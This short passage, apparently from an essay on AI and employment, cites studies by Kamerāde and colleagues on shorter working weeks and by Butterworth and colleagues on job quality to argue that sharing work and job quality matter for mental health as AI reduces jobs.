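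People may not need a full-time job to get these benefits. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues studied more than 70,000 British adults and found that about eight hours of paid work a week was associated with as much improvement in mental health as longer hours. If AI reduces the amount of work, sharing what remains could protect more people than keeping some in full-time jobs and paying the others not to work, provided that people working shorter hours still had enough to live on.

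The quality of the job matters too. Peter Butterworth and colleagues (2011) followed more than 7,000 Australians and found that unemployed people who moved into insecure, stressful jobs with little control ended up with worse mental health than those who stayed unemployed. A clerk who loses her job to AI and takes one where software times her tasks may regain an income without any improvement in her mental health.
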